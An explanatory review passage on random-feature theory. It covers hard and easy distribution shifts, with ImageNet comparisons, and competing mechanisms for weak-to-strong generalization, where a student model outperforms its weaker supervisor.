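Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if the test inputs vary relatively more in directions that varied little during training. If the overall variance stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Suppose 20 of 100 input directions have variance 4 during training and the other 80 have variance 0.25, while test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. For ReLU features and 200 training samples, the formula gives a slope of 1.52, regardless of the label noise. So if widening the network lowers the ordinary test error by 0.10, the error on the shifted inputs falls by 0.152.

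The model also explains why larger networks can be more robust. Beyond the interpolation threshold, extra width lowers the error on both the original and the shifted data. Under a hard shift, it lowers the shifted error faster, so the gap shrinks. The theory also gives a tuning-related reason to prefer wide networks. At infinite width and equal overall variance, the best ridge penalty is the same for every shift, so an engineer can tune it on the original distribution. For narrower networks, a penalty tuned this way can leave an error peak on the shifted inputs.

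Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the prediction with published accuracies on ImageNet. The slope was above 1 for greyscale versions of the images and below 1 for images on which human annotators agreed strongly, as expected for a hard and an easy shift. The match is only qualitative. The theoretical line relates the squared errors of networks that differ only in width, whereas the published classifiers differ in much more and were scored by accuracy. The theoretical relation stays nearly linear under small ridge penalties, but it is clearly not linear when there are fewer hidden units than samples. Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra offered a competing explanation in 2021, deriving linear trends from assumptions about how similar the classifiers' predictions are.

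### When several mechanisms produce the same effect

The random-feature results prove that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining or learned features, so the effect alone is not evidence that a language model had hidden knowledge of the task. But the results do not show that early stopping or a ridge penalty caused the improvement in GPT-4, because other solvable models produce the same effect through other mechanisms.

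*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a two-layer network with prior knowledge of the task and attributes its success to features that the weak labels bring out. Burns and colleagues gave a similar explanation. Junsoo Oh, Jerry Song and Chulhee Yun, in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), study a linear convolutional network that supervises a nonlinear one. Their student is not pretrained but does learn features.

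The limits on the effect also vary between models. The bound of Medvedev and colleagues implies that if the supervisor is barely better than a constant prediction, the student's error is nearly 0.75 or more. Wu and Sahai instead study classification, where only the sign of the output matters. In their model, a student can succeed even when its supervisor's labels are close to random guesses.

The measured gains also don't identify a single mechanism. In the example with 600 hidden units, the student recovers 92% of the gap in squared error at the best stopping time. Its recovery passes through 50% twice, first while learning the linear part and again while copying the supervisor's errors. If the stopping time can be chosen freely, the model could match almost any measured recovery, so matching the figure of one half for GPT-4 is only weak evidence for it.

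A better test is how the gain changes with training. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study of language models by Dan Busbridge and co-workers, in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually removed the student's advantage. The random-feature models predict this decline, but a pretrained student might also lose its advantage if long training on wrong labels overwrote what it had learned in pretraining.

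Under the more specific random-feature explanation, the supervisor's errors lie mostly in components that the student learns slowly. Researchers could check this by computing a pretrained model's tangent kernel and measuring how the supervisor's errors are spread over the kernel's eigenvectors. Even if this were true, pretraining could still be essential, because it would determine which components the student learns first.
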